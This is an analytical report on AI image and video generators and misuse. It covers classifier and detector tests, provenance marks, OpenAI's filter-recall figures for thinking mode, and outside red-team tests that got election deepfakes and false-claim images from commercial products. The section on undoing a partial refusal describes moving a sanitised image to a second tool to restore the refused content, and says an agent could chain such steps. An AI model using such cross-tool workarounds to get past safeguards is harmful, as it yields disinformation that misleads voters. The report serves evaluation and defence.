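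The researchers first gave each model 1,184 prompts meant to produce sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise unsafe images. With external safety filters off, each model made ten images per prompt, and an automated classifier counted the unsafe ones. On a set of 30 long, detailed prompts, the two diffusion models produced 20% and 28% unsafe images, and the other five models produced between 30% and 61%.

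Much of this gap seems to come from the diffusion models failing to parse the prompts. On 50 complicated prompts, they produced garbled images 66% and 80% of the time, while no other model exceeded 4.5%. Replacing the unsafe words with harmless ones barely changed these rates, so the garbling came from the difficult language and not from refusals. The classifier almost always counted garbled images as safe. A planner that rewrote confusing requests in plain words might remove this accidental protection.

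When three of the language models reworded the long prompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.37 to between 0.12 and 0.25, according to the supplement to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. Leng and colleagues had also suspected that language models make unsafe prompts worse when they expand them. The supplement shows that the safety gap depends partly on the classifier. A second classifier, which agreed less often with human judgements, flagged fewer unsafe images from Janus than from either diffusion model on the long prompts.

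The researchers tested how well four detectors recognise fakes by having each model make images from 2,000 ordinary photo captions. The detectors were generally worse at spotting the multimodal models' images than the diffusion models'. In the most extreme case, a detector called AIorNot-SigLIP2 caught over 81% of the diffusion models' images from one set of captions, but only 60% of VILA-U's and 48% of Janus's.

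This gap came mostly from the detectors' training data. When the researchers trained another detector, DE-FAKE, on real images and fakes from all seven models, it caught over 90% of each model's fakes. When they trained it on fakes from Janus alone, it caught nearly all of Janus's fakes but did poorly on those from the other models.

One difference remained after the broader training. More detailed prompts made the multimodal models' images harder to detect, but hardly affected detection of the diffusion models' images. Planners write detailed prompts, so this is the closest evidence that planning itself could make fakes harder to recognise. The result comes from one detector and from research models weaker than current commercial ones.

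### What people can still spot

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested people on the kinds of photos submitted in legal disputes, such as dented cars, damaged goods and receipts. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of each of 200 real photos, and six generators made a picture from each description. 136 people judged 20 images each, half of them real, and four multimodal language models judged all 1,400 images.

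| Generator | Fakes people caught | Fakes the AI judges caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

GPT-4o acted as a simple planner here and gave all six generators essentially the same prompts. People caught 93% of one generator's fakes but less than half of another's, and most of that difference must come from the generators rather than the planning.

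Tan and colleagues slightly understate how well people did on the two hardest generators by describing their results as indistinguishable from chance. People called 35.8% of the real photos fake, compared with 48.5% of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, so they could tell the two apart a little. On an equal mix of both, they would be right about 56% of the time. The AI judges never called a real photo fake, but they did so by accepting most of the convincing fakes.

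Fake documents also make people doubt real ones. Participants rejected 51% of the real receipts, a higher share than in any other category, and missed 29% of the fake ones. Those who said they were completely certain were right 82% of the time, so confidence was a useful but imperfect guide.

### Training people to recognise faces

People may get better at recognising fabricated media with training. *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, *PNAS*, June 2026) reports that training nearly doubled 45 people's average accuracy on faces they hadn't seen before. Everyone improved, and the best performers became almost perfect. A separate group that took the test twice without training showed that practice at the test didn't explain the gains, and the researchers repeated the result online.

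*Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes six blocks of 96 training tasks. In each task, participants learned whether a face was real and rated one of its general qualities, such as symmetry or memorability. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real ones, but less expressive, distinctive and memorable. The researchers didn't tell participants how to use these differences.

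Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at around 50% or lower. That fits the results of *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, in which untrained people did worse than chance because they found AI faces more convincing than real ones. Teaching people to look for visual errors has had mixed results. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, it raised accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points and made people worse at recognising real faces.

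The *PNAS* study used only faces from StyleGAN, an older family of generators. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, the researchers still need to find out whether the training works on other AI faces, and they are working on making its benefits last. The training also wouldn't help anyone judge the notice on the clinic's door, because the notice has no face in it.

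### Detectors and the newest generators

In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four recent detectors on images from GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, and from Google's Nano Banana 2. For each generator, they used 726 real and 726 fake images, including natural scenes, documents, receipts and social media posts. They compared the results with the detectors' accuracy on two older benchmarks.

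| Detector | Older benchmarks | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 92% and 97% | 83% | 81% |
| GAPL | 97% and 97% | 75% | 81% |
| IAPL | 97% and 96% | 70% | 72% |
| PGC | 98% and 91% | 57% | 73% |

Guessing would score 50%, so PGC fell from nearly perfect to barely useful on GPT-Image-2. Better fakes don't explain the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues shrank every image and added compression and slight blur to imitate online sharing, and PGC then labelled 81% of the real photos of natural scenes and similar subjects as fake. The new benchmark also has more documents than the older ones. The researchers didn't compare images made with and without thinking mode, so the effect of planning can't be separated from other causes.

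These failures may be temporary. Zhang and colleagues trained their own detector on half of the new images, and it classified 88% to 96% of the rest correctly, depending on the generator and type of image. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, FOX, that achieved an average AUC of 97.4 on 14 generators even though it was not trained on any of them. AUC is the percentage of the time that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image.

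A high score on unfamiliar generators is encouraging, but those generators already existed when the researchers ran the test. A detector learns patterns that separate real images from the fakes it has seen, and a new generator may not produce the same patterns. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) compares this to malware detection, where new kinds of malware appear after a company has installed its defences. A detector that has started to miss fakes still scores well on its original test, so its users may not notice the change. AUC also doesn't depend on where users set the cutoff for calling an image fake, and a cutoff that suits today's generators may not suit the next one.

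### Gradual decline or sudden drop?

The best evidence on change over time comes from Chrysidis and colleagues, who tested three specialised detectors and three general-purpose models on about 21,700 images posted on X between 2023 and 2025. Half were AI-generated and half were real images shared with misleading claims.

All six systems caught fewer fakes over time. From early 2023 to late 2025, the share of fakes caught by the detector RINE fell from 75% to 39%, an average of about 7 percentage points every six months. The share caught by Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose model, fell from 82% to 62%. The systems didn't become much more likely to label real images as fake.

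A gradual decline on social media can hide a sudden drop on a particular generator. Suppose a detector catches 95% of an old generator's images and 40% of a new one's. If w is the new generator's share of the fakes that people post, the detector catches

0.95(1 − w) + 0.40w

of them. As w rises from 0 to 20%, 40% and 60%, the share it catches falls from 95% to 84%, 73% and 62%. The detector failed on the new generator from the first day, but its overall performance declined only as more people used that generator.

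Tests that separate the generators show large differences in detection. The AI judges in Tan and colleagues' study caught 40% of the fakes from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image but only 6% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, though the second is also a more expensive class of model. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes earlier work in which detectors trained on older generators performed significantly worse on newer ones after major changes in architecture. So detection probably fails suddenly for some generators while declining gradually for the public as a whole.

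Planning in ChatGPT can't explain the decline on X, because the data end before OpenAI released thinking mode in April 2026. The data may also understate the problem. They include only fakes that X users noticed and wrote notes about, so the most convincing ones may be missing.

### What provenance marks can show

Provenance marks record where a file came from, so people don't have to judge it by its appearance. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes two kinds that the company adds to its images. C2PA metadata, which is attached to the file, is a cryptographically signed record of how the image was made or edited. SynthID, Google's watermark, is an invisible pattern in the image itself.

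The metadata carries more information than the watermark, but ordinary uploads, format changes and screenshots can remove it, while the watermark usually survives. If OpenAI's public checking tool finds either mark, it can confirm that an image came from OpenAI. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because the image may have lost its marks. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* points out that the image could also come from a generator that doesn't add SynthID.

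A planned video can be harder to recognise as fabricated because it may combine the output of several tools. Suppose an agent gets its pictures from an open model that adds no watermark and its voice from a company that adds one, then edits them together in a program that discards metadata. A checker might identify the voice as synthetic but find nothing in the pictures. Watermarks and metadata also identify the tools that made the pictures and sound, but not necessarily the agent that planned the video's content.

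Microsoft Research's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) modelled 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints (used to match a file against known files). Only 20 allowed high-confidence authentication, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. Those 20 required either an intact signed record that matched the content or a watermark that led to a stored copy of such a record.

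Platforms also have to read the marks and show them to users. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* describes a March 2026 audit in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models, but many other platforms had significant gaps.

Even a mark that survives can't show whether a claim is true. The clinic's own poster might carry an AI label and be accurate. In Chrysidis and colleagues' collection, 60% of the misleading image posts used real images in a false context, and 16% used AI-generated ones. A camera could produce a properly signed photo of a false notice taped to the clinic's door. For important decisions, Wu and colleagues recommend confirming the claim through an independent channel, which here could mean phoning the clinic.

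## Do the safeguards of released products hold when the generator reasons?

The clearest evidence comes from April 2026, when OpenAI ran prompts written to elicit forbidden images through ChatGPT Images 2.0 with thinking mode off and on. With thinking on, the system made far fewer forbidden images, but the filters missed a larger share of them. These two changes cancelled out, so slightly under 1% of attempts got a forbidden image past the safeguards in either mode. Outside testers have succeeded much more often in getting deceptive images from released products, partly because they count different things as failures.

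### The same prompts with and without thinking

OpenAI tested 3,112 prompts covering every category its image policy forbids, such as violence and sexual content. Thinking mode produced so few violating images on the first run that the company ran the prompts again, for a total of 6,944 images. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the image broke the policy.

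OpenAI then worked out which of the violating images would have been caught by its two safeguards, the prompt filter and the reasoning model that monitors images. Recall is the share of violating images that a safeguard catches.

| Measure | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images, before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Recall of the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
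| Recall of the image monitor | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images that escaped both | 27 | 58 |
| Escapes as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The combined recall is lower than the sum of the two recalls because the safeguards often catch the same images. In thinking mode, the monitor caught 357 of the 464 violating images, and the prompt filter caught 49 that the monitor missed.

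The three recall figures are shares of the violating images, while the last row is a share of all images. With thinking mode on, the share of violating images that the filters missed rose from 3.9% to 12.5%, but the share of images that were violating before filtering fell by more than two thirds. These changes nearly offset each other, so the last row, which matters most to a person trying to get a forbidden picture, barely changed.

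The numbers 27 and 58 are too small to rule out a real difference between the two modes. If every attempt were independent, the true escape rate in thinking mode could be anywhere from about 40% lower to 50% higher than in instant mode. Repeated runs of the same prompt aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Why the filters caught a smaller share

OpenAI attributes the smaller number of violating images to safe completions, its method of training the thinking model to turn an adversarial request into a safe one instead of drawing what the user asked for. This doesn't directly explain why recall fell, but the training could have lowered recall even if the filters worked as well as before.

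Suppose 100 violating images come from 90 blatant requests and 10 disguised ones. The filters catch all of the blatant ones and half of the disguised ones, so their recall is 95% and five images escape. If a planner then turns 80 of the blatant requests into harmless pictures, only 10 blatant and 10 disguised requests still produce violating images. The same filters catch 15 of these 20, so recall falls to 75%, although the number of images that escape is still five.

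OpenAI's numbers look a lot like this. With thinking mode, the filters caught about 585 violating images per 10,000 attempts, down from 2,114, while the number that escaped went from 87 to 84. If thinking mode had prevented violations at the same rate whether or not the filters would have caught them, escapes would have fallen to about 26. It seems to have prevented mostly images that the filters would have stopped anyway.

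Another possibility is that planning creates violations that are harder to catch. A user might type a harmless-sounding prompt, and the planner might then look up the details and add the forbidden content itself, leaving little in the prompt for the filter to detect. This would fit the prompt filter's especially large drop in recall, but so would the first explanation, since blatant requests are the easiest for a filter to detect and also the easiest for a planner to make safe.

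The published totals can't answer this question because thinking mode and instant mode produced different pools of violating images. One would have to compare the results prompt by prompt. If the images that got past the filters in thinking mode came from the same prompts as those in instant mode, the filters are probably no worse than before. If they came from new prompts, planning has opened new ways around the filters.

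Whether planning makes violations harder to catch matters most if users find a way to defeat the safe-completion training. Suppose violating images then returned to 22% of attempts. If the filters are as good as before, they would catch 96.1% of those images, and escapes would stay near 0.9% of attempts. But if planning makes violations harder to catch and recall stays at 87.5%, escapes would rise to about 2.8%.

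The grader can also make mistakes. If it misses the same harmful images as the image monitor, the test will count those images as safe.

### Images 2.5

OpenAI published results for two newer image models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, on September 8, 2026. By then it had changed some of the safeguards. Language models now checked requests against the policy, and to catch malicious edits, the system examined uploaded pictures together with the user's instructions.

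The table shows the percentage of adversarial prompts that ended with the user seeing an unsafe image.

| Category | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |

None of the differences between the new models and Images 2.0 is statistically significant. The apparent steady progress in the political percentages reflects counts of one, two and three images out of 282 prompts.

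The improvement was clearer before filtering. Sunburst responded to 77.0% of the prompts with an image the grader considered safe, compared with 75.2% for Images 2.0, a significant difference. As with thinking mode, more of the safety came from the model itself rather than from the filters.

September's results can't be combined with April's to show a trend. Images 2.0 had an escape rate of about 0.9% in April's test and 1.64% in September's, so something about the prompts, the grading or the system must have changed. OpenAI also doesn't report September results separately for thinking mode, so it's unclear whether the filters still missed a larger share of violating images in that mode.

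Sunburst's safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 9.2% of the political ones. Another 90.4% of the political prompts produced an image that the grader considered safe. Many of these images may have been harmless versions of what the prompts asked for, but OpenAI was grading them against its own policy, and someone else might call some of them disinformation.

### Six generators before an election

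The Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan law and policy institute, tested six image generators in the spring of 2026 and again in October, shortly before the US midterm elections. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes images from the first round, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. All six generators produced fake election material.

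The center had also given false election claims to six chatbots as text. All six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed, though they made some factual errors in their rebuttals. Adding a language model to an image generator therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will refuse to illustrate claims it would reject in conversation.

*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that by October only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT had sometimes made realistic fakes in the spring, but now consistently responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that two other products had made convincing fakes easier to create and that the rest had changed little. Google's Gemini made more realistic images than before and no longer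 added a visible watermark, although an invisible one remained. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, but garbled some of the text.

Safeguards both tightened and loosened within about six months. Meta AI's fake order is a small example of a jump that nobody could have foreseen by tracking its image quality, because the earlier obstacle was a refusal.

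Ahmed also compared ChatGPT's fast version with its slower one, which reasons before responding. In the first round, the slower version would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and it refused to remove the label. The fast version removed it on request. In October, the fast version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower version refused completely. The slower version was more cautious both times, which fits OpenAI's finding that thinking mode makes fewer violating images. But the comparison used a single document and tested versions of the chatbot, which may not match the image generator's two modes exactly.

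### Undoing a partial refusal

Some of the generators complied only in part. When the testers asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway's generator produced the scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots. The testers then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to replace the mail with ballots, and it did.

This is a problem for the way OpenAI measures thinking mode. Like Runway's substitution, a safe completion often gives the user most of a picture without the part that breaks the rules. A test of one product will count that picture as safe, even if another product can restore the missing part with one instruction. The fall in violating images from 22.0% to 6.7% may therefore overstate the protection against someone who uses several tools. Ahmed suggests that an outright refusal is sometimes better. A refusal leaves nothing to edit in a second tool, but it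 also gives nothing to users with a legitimate reason to ask.

An agent could carry out both steps by itself. It would have to recognise what the first tool had left out and find a second tool that would add it. Critic loops already do this kind of checking and revising.

### Asking for specific false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests generators by asking them to illustrate provably false claims. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) report in *OpenAI's Sora* that the video generator Sora 2 made realistic videos for 16 of 20 such claims, five of which originated with Russian disinformation operations. In December, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) found in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* that Nano Banana Pro made images for all 30 false claims they tried about politicians, public health and well-known brands.

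With so few claims, the percentages are rough. A result of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. Even so, a result of 30 out of 30 makes a true rate below 88% unlikely for claims of the same kind.

In late October 2026, NewsGuard reported that OpenAI's new image generator made images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases (*Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026). In December, NewsGuard reported that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false claims about European leaders (*Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*, 2026).

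An older test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* (March 2024), tried 40 prompts on four popular image tools and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. The testers used different prompts, products and standards, so the 41%, 80% and 100% results don't establish a rising trend.

### Under 1% or 80%?

In September, OpenAI found that its newest models produced unsafe images for fewer than 1% of political prompts. In October, NewsGuard got false images of candidates from an OpenAI generator 80% of the time, which does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding.

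Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. OpenAI counts images that break its policy, while NewsGuard counts images that advance a false claim. Some companies' policies may not cover election falsehoods. During the Brennan Center's tests, Grok responded that election disinformation wasn't listed among its disallowed activities. When a developer's own test counts only policy violations, a weaker policy can make its product look safer.

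Definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, though. Sunburst produced "safe" images for 90.4% of OpenAI's political prompts. To reach an 80% failure rate on those prompts, NewsGuard would have to reject almost nine out of ten of the images. More likely, the prompts also differed.

Results depend heavily on the subject. In October, the Brennan Center got only cartoons from ChatGPT when it asked about election fraud, while NewsGuard usually got what it requested when it asked about candidates. According to Notebookcheck, the German newsroom CORRECTIV cautioned that different prompts or news outlets could change the results of its own test of AI models.

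The tests also differ in how hard the tester tries. OpenAI uses a fixed set of prompts and counts each image separately. The Brennan Center's testers asked for follow-up changes and moved a picture from one product to another. A real user can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 0.84% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one forbidden image 57% of the time. The real chance depends on the request, because some prompts probably get through often and most never do.

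OpenAI's number is more useful for comparing two versions of its own system, because it comes from running the same thousands of prompts on both. NewsGuard's number comes closer to measuring whether the generator will illustrate a particular lie, which is what a propagandist would want to know, but it depends on a small number of claims that the testers chose. Neither number measures how often ordinary users try to make such images, because both sets of prompts were chosen to provoke failures.

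### Violations and believable images

All of these tests measure whether a system produced something it shouldn't have, not whether anyone would believe the image or change their mind because of it. EconoTimes notes that the Brennan Center's results don't show how many voters saw such images or were influenced by them.

A count of violations gives a fake executive order with garbled text the same weight as a flawless one. This matters especially for thinking mode, which researches and plans each image. If the 0.84% of images that got past the safeguards in thinking mode were more convincing than the 0.87% that did in instant mode, the harm could be greater even though the rates are nearly the same. OpenAI acknowledges that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.0 could make deepfakes more convincing, but its test graded only whether images broke the rules.

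The test also counted one image per attempt, but thinking mode can produce a set that shows the same invented event from several angles, which might be more believable than any single picture. A set could also do harm even if each picture in it passes a filter. For example, a photo of a polling station, a photo of a locked door and a notice with a new address could together send voters to the wrong place.

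Some deception can't be seen in any single output. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to write the stories and to invent seven journalists as their authors. Ahmed recounts that the copy was good enough for legitimate outlets to publish. A filter that checked one article at a time could have found nothing wrong with many of the stories, because part of the deception was that the journalists didn't exist.

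## Can the point at which misuse becomes serious be predicted?

People can often predict what kinds of misuse a new media generator will lead to, but there is little evidence that anyone can predict when the misuse will become serious. The timing depends on several factors, and researchers have measured trends for only some of them. A company can also suddenly bring serious misuse forward by releasing a product with weak safeguards.

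### What a forecast needs

To forecast when fabricated videos will regularly keep people away from events like the town clinic's vaccination day, someone would need to know how good planners and generators will be and how much each adds to the other. They would also need to know what a video will cost, how many people will want to make one, whether those people can get the tools, and how well the defences will work.

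| What the forecast needs | What researchers have measured | Is there a trend to extend? |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's ability | Scores in maths, coding and long tasks | Yes, but persuasion has few repeated measurements |
| Generator's realism | How often people and detectors catch fakes | Partly, for detectors on X |
| Interaction of the two | A few experiments on single systems | No |
| Cost | Single figures, such as $2.21 for a CogenPVG video | Not for complete planned videos |
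| Willing users | Operations that companies caught | No |
| Access | Downloads and variants of open models | Partly, but one release can change it overnight |
| Defences | Refusals, filter recall, detector accuracy | No steady one |

A precise number in one row can't make up for a missing number in another. If a forecaster knows exactly how many people each fake video will mislead, but anywhere from 100 to 10,000 people might make one, the forecast of total harm is still uncertain by a factor of 100.

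Defences are hard to reduce to one trend because language models are used both to produce misinformation and to detect it. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe models that write false stories, models that check them, and attacks that trick the checkers, for example by planting false documents where a checker will search. They argue that researchers should measure risk across this whole system and within a realistic budget, not just a detector's accuracy.

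### Extending a line

The simplest forecasting method is to extend the trend in past test scores. The result can depend heavily on the starting point and scale the forecaster chooses.

FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard maths problems, is a good example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the best score before 2025 at 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's then-new reasoning model o3. By the end of 2025, the best score was 40.7%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that it had reached 94% by September 2026. The table shows what someone at the end of 2025 would have predicted for September by extending the previous year's growth.

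| Score at the start of 2025 | Straight line | Steady growth in the odds | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, without o3 | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| 24%, with o3 | 53% | 55% | 94% |

The odds are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. They grew about 34-fold in 2025, from a starting point of 2% of problems solved. Some of Todd's forecasts were too low because he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, when on this kind of curve it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

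The best prediction in the table comes from treating the arrival of reasoning models as part of the trend. Nobody could be sure of that at the time, since adding reasoning might have been a one-time gain. Forecasters of planned media face the same problem when they decide whether the gain from adding a planner will repeat.

Forecasters can also combine many tests into a measure of general ability, then fit a curve that relates this measure to performance on a specific task. This works only if performance on the task closely tracks general ability. Lourie and colleagues' results suggest that for many tasks it doesn't. It may not for persuasion either, since the size of commercial models was a poor predictor of how persuasive they were.

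### How well forecasters have done

In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of AI progress. Most were too slow.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
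| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a maths problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

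Epoch AI looked at predictions for 2025 alone and found the median forecast much closer. It was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40%, and about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use. Forecasting only a year ahead probably helped. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills and the one most relevant to misuse, where the median was 20 points too low.

Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects better than its abilities, which arrived sooner than expected. Most expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has happened. Misuse also depends on how people adopt the tools, so someone who makes every forecast earlier because AI's abilities arrived early could predict serious misuse too soon.

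### Gains after release

A model can become more capable after its release when people give it tools, better prompts or additional software. Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and estimated how much more computing power in training would have produced the same gains. Most improvements were equivalent to a more than fivefold increase in training compute, and some to a more than twentyfold increase. Any additional training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

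The same conversion works for the 2025 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where ten times more computing power in training added 1.6 percentage points. A gain of g points is therefore worth an increase of about

10^(g/1.6)

A one-sentence instruction in the prompt to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points, about as much as using nearly 30 times the computing power. Using a critic to choose among drafts added about as much for open models, but for commercial models it added only as much as slightly more than doubling the computing power. These comparisons are rough because the 1.6-point figure behind them comes from models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way.

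The tools people build around a media generator can matter as much as the generator itself. Zhang and colleagues' agent and Li and colleagues' trained planner both raised scores sharply without changing the generator, so a forecast based on the generator's abilities at release would have missed both improvements.

Such methods can also spread quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out autonomous cyberattacks. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports the same approach in every class of attacker investigated, including lone individuals. By September 2026, anyone could download software that reproduced much of it.

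### Two known trends and one unknown

Even perfect forecasts of the planner and the generator may not reveal when their combination will cross a threshold. Suppose misuse counts as serious once a fabricated video lowers attendance at the clinic by 10 percentage points among people who see it. In January 2027, the planner contributes P = 2 points and the generator contributes R = 1. Each contribution then grows by exactly half a point a year. The total effect is

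P + R + kPR

where k sets the size of the interaction. After t years, P is 2 + 0.5t and R is 1 + 0.5t.

| k | Effect in January 2027 | Date the effect reaches 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 points | January 2034 |
| 0.5 | 4 points | November 2029 |
| 1 | 5 points | September 2028 |
| 2 | 7 points | September 2027 |

The crossing could be less than nine months away or seven years away, although both trends are smooth and the forecaster knows them exactly.

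In the last row, the interaction adds 4 points, more than the 3 points from the separate contributions. A large interaction is hard to rule out, because in Song and colleagues' advertising system the interaction was 2.7 times the sum of the separate gains. That result doesn't establish a likely value of k, since it came from a model judge and didn't involve adding a planner to a generator.

A single measurement would narrow the forecast a lot. If an experiment in January 2027 found a combined effect of 5 points, give or take 1, then k would be between 0.5 and 1.5, and the crossing would fall between February 2028 and November 2029. This range assumes that k stays the same as the components improve and that there are no sudden gains after release. If k were 1, for example, a new training method that immediately added one point to the planner's contribution would move the crossing from September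 2028 to December 2027.

### Sexual deepfakes, first as images and then as video

Sexual deepfakes are probably the best evidence that misuse can follow a predictable pattern. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that video generators are repeating what happened with image generators in 2022, and that developers' choices strongly affect how much abuse follows.

OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April 2022 but kept the model on its own servers and filtered both prompts and images. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people managed to use it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights, so anyone could download and modify it. Its training data included sexual content, and users could easily turn off its safety filter.

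The early abuse mostly targeted celebrities. In September, researchers released DreamBooth, a method that trains an image model to depict a specific person from three to five photos. Anyone with a few pictures on social media could now be targeted. This important gain in capability came after the image model's release and required neither a larger model nor a planner.

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The reports covered several kinds of child sexual exploitation, so the totals don't measure deepfakes alone. The rise came well after the technical breakthroughs of 2022, which makes it hard to choose one date when misuse became serious.

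Kamachee and colleagues searched online communities for ten popular families of open-weight video models. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 40% of search hits in sexual communities on Reddit, compared with 16% in general ones. On Civitai, a site where people share models and their output, it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos but also 91% of the others, so much of its dominance there reflects general popularity.

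The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, reported a 26,362% rise in realistic AI-generated abuse videos between 2024 and 2025. The number grew to about 265 times what it had been, which suggests that the foundation found very few in 2024. Such a low annual count is of little help in predicting the next year's.

The analysis by Kamachee and colleagues is only a partial test of prediction, because people were already abusing video models when it was written. Kamachee and colleagues also concentrated on open-weight models and the sites that share them. At around the same time, people began using Grok, a closed product built into a social network, to make sexualised images in large numbers. Their argument about weak safeguards fits Grok, but a regulator who watched only open models would have missed this misuse.

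### What influence operations used AI for

Influence operations have a different record because producing propaganda was never their only difficulty. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped such operations produce and translate more material but didn't solve their main problem, getting it to people in a credible way.

OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes two operations that got further than most. The Russian operation controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America, and the Iranian one invented seven journalists whose articles reached real news outlets. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives OpenAI's ratings of their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Anthropic used the same scale in its September report.

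| Operation | What it used AI for | Planning combined with media? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, in Latin America | Mostly internal reports, plus fake documents and audio scripts | In part | 5 |
| Iranian, with fake journalists | Editing articles and pitching them to editors | No | 4 |
| Russian, in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, graphics and managing staff | In part | 4 |
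| Bangladeshi fake news | Headlines, stories and image prompts for videos | Yes | 3 |
| Iranian opposition network | Posing as an activist, and animated speakers | Yes | 2 |
| French advertising agency | Thousands of articles for about 70 fake news sites | No | 2 |
| Kenyan political campaign | Posts in batches of 50 | No | 1 |

The Russian operation in Latin America was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced most of the centre's original content (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026). Some of the operators' fakes spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). But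 OpenAI judged that both operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

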